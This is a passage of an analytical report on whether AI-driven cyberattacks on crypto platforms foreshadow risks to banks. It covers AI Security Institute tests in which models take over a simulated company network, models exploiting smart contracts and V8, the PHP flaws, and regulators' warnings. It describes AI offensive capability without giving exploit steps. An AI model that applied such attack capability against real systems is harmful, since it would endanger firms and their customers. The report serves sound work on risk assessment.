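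The order in which the skills arrived is more encouraging. Public models were exploiting over half of newly robbed contracts by December 2025. About four months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model covered here that could regularly take control of V8. Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available 6 to 12 months after May 2026, so the gap for attackers without special access would be about 11 to 17 months.

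A plausible reason for the gap is that finding the flaw is most of the work in attacking a smart contract, while a browser attacker must then get past defences that contracts mostly don't have. But this is only one case of one skill following another, and the next gap could be much shorter. The gap also depends on developers' controls. With OpenAI's usual safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym attack.

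These tests also provide little evidence about the kind of theft banks should fear most. At Bangladesh Bank, the thieves sent orders that SWIFT accepted as genuine, much as Binance's signing service accepted its attackers' orders. Large infrastructure compromises at exchanges are therefore a closer parallel for banks than code exploits are.

The closest AI test is a simulated attack on a company's network, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, that takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. The ESRB reports that models released in late 2025 completed 34% of it on average. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed all of it in some attempts. Agents became able to take over a simulated company network at about the same time as Mythos Preview became able to take control of V8, and a few months after agents became good at stealing from smart contracts.

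### Targets that money doesn't mark

The case for carry-over depends on attackers wanting money. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that states may want intelligence, disruption or strategic advantage, and that some individuals act for notoriety or ideology. Someone who wants to cut off a city's water has no reason to rob a crypto exchange first. The espionage campaigns of 2025 and 2026 show that attackers with such motives already use AI.

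A flaw in widely used software can threaten millions of owners even if none of them is a rich target. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

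Five days after the fixes, attackers had exploited decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A decoy holds nothing worth stealing, so the attackers were probably trying any server they could find. The main early harm was disruption to sites whose owners were protecting themselves.

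Crypto thefts gave no warning of this. The Binance theft came eight days after the fixes, and its known causes did not involve PHP. For flaws in common software, decoys give better early warning than rich targets. A researcher can record when a fix comes out and when the first attack on a decoy succeeds, and see whether the time between them is shrinking.

### What regulators expect

Financial regulators warned about AI and cyberattacks for much of 2026. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) warns that attack and defence at machine speed could outpace human responders, and that shared suppliers could spread an incident from one firm to many. On 31 August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point to finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators. He called for preparation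 for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

The headline's phrase about cyber risk comes in a passage about advanced AI in the FSB (2026) press release, after separate warnings about debt and share prices. The phrase can more naturally mean the most immediate concern about AI, although the headline makes cyber risk sound like the greatest danger to the financial system.

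In early September the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned that advanced AI was exposing existing weaknesses in firms' defences, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Australian regulators had just warned that flaws which once took experts months to find could now be found and exploited in minutes. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

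These warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the ESRB and Aldasoro and colleagues both rely on the same British tests of the same few models. The ESRB also acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. Most of the warnings came before the Bitget and Binance thefts and were mainly a response to the arrival of Mythos Preview and similar models, so tests of AI gave regulators an earlier signal than the largest crypto thefts did.

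One ESRB scenario fits the early-warning idea, but forecasters can't count it as evidence that crypto will suffer first, because the ESRB assumed this in writing it. The scenario is hypothetical, and the ESRB attaches no probability to it. In it, criminals with advanced AI target organisations that combine weak security with money that is easy to move. Several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, while most banks lose little and the authorities have to step in to deal with one failing bank.

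The aftermath of the KelpDAO theft is a better guide to how the damage from a theft might spread. The thieves used most of the stolen tokens as collateral for loans on Aave, the largest DeFi lender. Depositors feared that the tokens were worthless and withdrew about $9 billion in two days, according to the Miami Herald. Aave needed a rescue although nobody had broken into it, and withdrawals spread to platforms with no link to the theft. Banks can also suffer runs, but central banks can lend to them and most countries insure deposits, so withdrawals may be slower than they were at Aave.

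### Are defenders keeping up?

Defenders are finding more flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Across all software, researchers published about seven critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The bulletin also cites a security company's view that most bounty programmes are cutting payouts, another sign that flaws have become easier to find. Published flaws also increase as the software industry grows and more people look for them, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase.

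Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Writing an attack used to take long enough for most organisations to update first. The ESRB reports that current models can cut that time from weeks to hours.

Suppose a bank needs ten days to test and install a fix. It is safe if attackers need three weeks to build an attack, but if they need only one day, it is exposed for nine days for each flaw. With one critical flaw a month, that is about 108 days a year, and with two a month, up to 216. The bank would be in much more danger even if its security team worked as well as before, or a little better.

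The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long run. Aldasoro and colleagues are less definite, but note that a defender has to protect every system while an attacker needs only one way in. Neither gives a date for when the balance might change. The timing depends partly on suppliers that banks don't control. Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, that European authorities were facing calls to act on poor patching by large technology companies.
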